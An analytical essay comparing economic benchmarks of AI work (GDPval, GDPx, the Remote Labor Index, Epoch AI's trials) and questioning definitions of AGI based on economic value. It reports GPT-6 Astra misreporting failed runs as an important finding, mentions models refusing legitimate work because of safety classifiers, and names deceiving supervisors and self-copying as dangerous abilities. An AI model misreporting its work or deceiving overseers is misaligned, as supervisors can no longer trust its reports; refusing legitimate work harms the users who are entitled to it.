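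OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Days earlier, Sam Altman, the company's head, had called AGI a poorly defined term. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Brockman emphasized the model's ability to operate a computer as a person does. Office software already has an interface for people, so an AI that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard doesn't need engineers to connect it to each program. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

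That is progress on a skill many jobs require. But the launch results Franzen lists cover computer use, mathematics, science, programming, engineering design, hacking and the ARC games. None compares the model with workers across a range of occupations, which the charter's definition requires.

Mollick (2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to meet. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick points out that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

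### Choosing the work

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, tests AI on work selected to reflect the make-up of the American economy. It covers the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, software developers and property managers.

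Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other experts then compared the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

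This result doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could have replaced 83% of these professionals. Each task came with instructions and the necessary files, whereas workers often have to find out what their client wants. The benchmark also covers only the parts of a job that can be done at a desk. A nurse's task might be writing a consultation report, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the AI can calm a patient or change a dressing.

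Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that sampling by share of GDP is a mistake because it devotes much of the test to work for which nobody will buy the best models. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves. They also consider GDPval out of date because it appeared before AI agents could do much, although companies still report scores on it when they release models.

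The firm wrote the 206 tasks in its own benchmark, GDPx, with 14 specialist partners. The tasks cover 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (making AI do what people intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). The firm deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate are among GDPval's nine sectors.

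GDPval therefore reflects what employers pay people to do now, while GDPx reflects what its makers expect customers to pay AI to do. GDPx is more useful to an investor, but it depends on a forecast. That forecast could be partly self-fulfilling, because if developers train their models for these 11 domains, AI will probably sell best in them.

The best model's score of 12% on GDPx at launch doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in these domains, because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models rarely solve. They present the difficulty as an advantage because it leaves room to tell future models apart.

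Grading also makes a large difference. In law and finance, a model gets credit only if the whole task is right. Suppose a contract has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would score 90% with partial credit, but only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with all-or-nothing grading. The lower figure would be more informative to a client who can't sign a contract with a serious mistake, while a lawyer who plans to correct the draft anyway might prefer the higher one.

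### A different leader for each set of domains

At launch, the website *SemiAnalysis' GDPx* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first overall with 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, though different models led in different domains. Agents' Last Exam also measures professional work but covers many more industries. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize both Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing domains by their share of GDP or from the US government's list of occupations. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks a different model first than GDPx does.

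| Tasks included | Leading model |
|---|---|
| All 11 GDPx domains | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Biology and software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Recursive self-improvement and materials science | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full |
| Finance and law | None, since nearly every model scored 0 |
| Agents' Last Exam (55 sub-industries) | Gemini 4 Carbon |

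Gemini 4 Carbon would have ranked first on a benchmark of only biology and software engineering, while a benchmark of only self-improvement and materials science would have favoured GPT-6 Astra. Finance and law count toward the GDPx total but had almost no effect on the ranking, because a domain in which every model scores zero can't separate one model from another. The difficulty of the tasks can therefore determine which of the included domains affect the ranking.

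Some of these differences are unreliable. Of the 122 public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 (45.9%), Opus 5.5 passed 53 (43.4%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 52 (42.6%). The results on three or four tasks could easily change on a second attempt, and the models also ran in different harnesses. The three leading models were probably about equally good across many industries, with clearer strengths in particular ones.

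Kan and colleagues report that newer models had taken the lead on GDPx by late November, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. But they describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, so a software company that bought the model with the highest overall score might well have chosen the wrong one.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from work that clients had commissioned. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 per project. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another project, the AI gets only a recorded voiceover and has to make a one-minute cartoon advertisement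 for a tree-care company.

Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's, judging as a client who has to decide whether to accept the work. The index is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, up from 6. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out later and may do considerably better.

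GPT-5's results depend heavily on which work is tested. It scored 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities. It did at least as well as a professional in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons, but on only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. These two percentages use nearly the same standard, so most of the gap must come from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound.

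Fable 5 had a fair chance in these tests, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours and $150 for each project, and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. If it had spent the whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 including the failures ($150 ÷ 0.158), which is more than the average freelancer's fee. The real cost was lower because $150 was a cap, and AI prices fall fast, but a client would also have to pay someone to check the results.

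Checking the work is difficult. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be used to compare them but not to measure how much paid work they could do.

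Projects that took people longer were not harder for AI. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, tasks a skilled person does quickly. So an employer can't assume that AI will take over short jobs first and long ones later.

### The trial at Epoch AI

Staff jobs are usually less clearly defined than freelance projects, which start with a brief and end with a file. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account.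 It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Epoch AI graded the work against lists of requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count a 65% score as a failed task, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The unmet requirements may also be the difficult ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments.

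GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A supervisor who read only the summary might have believed it, which makes this kind of error worse than an obviously ugly chart.

In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its own capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. A model can therefore lead a general capability index and still not do a research organization's ordinary work to its satisfaction.

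The trials cover only eleven tasks at one research group, so they provide little evidence about AI's performance in hospitals or insurance offices. Epoch AI's staff also set the standard that AI had to meet to replace them. A new employee might also miss some requirements if nobody answered questions or gave feedback on a draft. Increasingly, only the hardest tasks remain in the trials. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the scores could stay below 100% while AI does more of the work.

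### From what societies reward to what a test should measure

Stephen argues that observers should judge AI by the jobs it can take over, because people have always called others intelligent for skills with productive value. But a description of how societies have judged intelligence can be true without supporting a recommendation about how to measure AI. For example, China's civil service examinations reflected what the Qing state valued, yet that is no reason to test AI on the Confucian classics.

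One could even draw the opposite lesson from human tests. If they are narrow because they followed the demands of schools, armies and employers, researchers designing tests for machines have a chance to avoid the same mistake. This account of human tests is also only partly true. The Swedish army kept testing vocabulary when a better vocabulary added very little to pay, and childhood scores predict length of life as well as success at work.

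Stephen needs another premise, about what a measure of AI is for, to get from the description to the recommendation. He could say that people most need to know which jobs AI can take. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on human intelligence tests. He would also have to account for the things that prices don't show.

### What prices don't show

Unpaid work is the most obvious omission. GDP rises when parents pay a nursery to look after their child, but not when they do it themselves. The International Labour Organization estimated in *Care Work and Care Jobs* (2018) that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care, the equivalent of two billion people working eight-hour days. An AI system could outperform humans at most economically valuable work and still be unable to look after a toddler or a confused grandparent, in which case few people would call its abilities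 as broad as a human's.

Defenders of this measure could estimate what this care would cost on the market and include it. That would help, but nurseries pay low wages, so care would still count for little per hour. Wages also depend on much besides skill. Numeracy, for example, raises wages more in some countries than in others.

Prices also change when AI learns to do the work, which makes a standard based on current prices harder to meet as AI improves. Suppose an economy spends $40 billion on translation and $60 billion on nursing, and AI learns to do all the translation but none of the nursing. At the old prices, it can do 40% of the valuable work. Competition then cuts the cost of the same amount of translation to $2 billion. At the new prices, AI can do only 2 ÷ 62, or about 3%, of the valuable work, although it has lost no ability. People would probably buy more translation once it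 was cheap, so the share would fall by less than this.

A tester can fix the prices at those of a particular year, as statisticians do when they adjust for inflation. This solves the arithmetic problem, but someone has to choose the year, and the weights will go out of date like the norms of an old intelligence test. Mental calculation once earned people money and admiration, so a test with weights from 1790 would have given a pocket calculator a very high score.

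The most serious omission is dangerous abilities that no client would pay for. Nobody commissions a model to deceive its supervisors or copy itself to another company's computers, so a sample of paid projects won't reveal whether it can. Economic tests do cover some dangerous abilities. GDPx includes cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement, all of which companies pay for, but its scores in these areas can understate what a model is able to do. Models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, and a blocked task counts as a failure.

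This probably explains some of the leaders in the table. Kan and colleagues attribute Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology partly to weaker safety classifiers. They publish a second ranking without biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and think either ranking could be called correct. When a model refuses legitimate work, its lower score is accurate for the customer, because a refusal doesn't help them. But the score is far too low as a measure of what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards. Scoring models this way also gives developers a small incentive to weaken the safeguards, since that would raise the score.

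### The case for tracking replacement

Supporters of economic measures can accept all this and reply that governments most need to track how much AI is replacing workers. A finance ministry that relies on wage taxes and an office that retrains unemployed people both need to know how much paid work AI can do, and neither has much use for a score in auditory processing. The Center for AI Safety offers the Remote Labor Index to policymakers for this purpose, and the index's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year is more useful to them than another record in mathematics.

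Paid work includes a very wide range of tasks, and a single system that could do most of them would have to reason, remember, communicate and learn. Success across the economy would therefore be strong evidence of broad ability, even if economic value is a poor definition of it. A test based on paid work is also harder to dismiss as artificial than a grid puzzle, because it uses work that somebody wanted done, such as a ring or a floor plan.

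This is a persuasive case for measuring AI's effect on paid work, which governments should do, but a weaker one for defining AGI by that measure. The scores don't directly show how many workers AI will replace, because that also depends on costs, the law and how employers divide up jobs. Epoch AI, for example, gave AI part of its chart-making, which is one step in some people's work. Governments also need to track more than employment. A security agency would care more about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, even if it could do very few jobs, than about one that could do all the country's bookkeeping.

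### Who should choose the goals

Different offices of the same government therefore need different measures. This fits the proposal in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart presented at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES). *Unsocial Intelligence* sorts existing definitions of AGI and finds that they rest on incompatible values, though researchers often present the definitions as technical. OpenAI's definition, for example, seems to leave the choice of values to the market, but choosing the market is itself a value judgement.

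They don't offer a better definition, but argue that people in different settings may reasonably want different things from machine intelligence, and that the choice of goals should be democratic and open to the people the technology affects. In a hospital, managers might test an AI system on how many patient records it can complete in an hour, nurses on how often they have to correct it, and patients on whether they understand its explanations. A company that consulted only the managers could build a system that scored well on their test but made the ward worse.

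The proposal would be slow and sometimes difficult to carry out. A system that can do most office work may affect almost everyone, but people with time and strong opinions could easily dominate a public consultation. Some comparisons also need a common standard, since countries could hardly agree on limits for dangerous models if each used its own test. Still, benchmark makers could take a first step with little effort by publishing the result for each domain and letting readers set the weights. Freelancers, clients and unpaid carers could then see which model, if any, is best at the work that matters to them.
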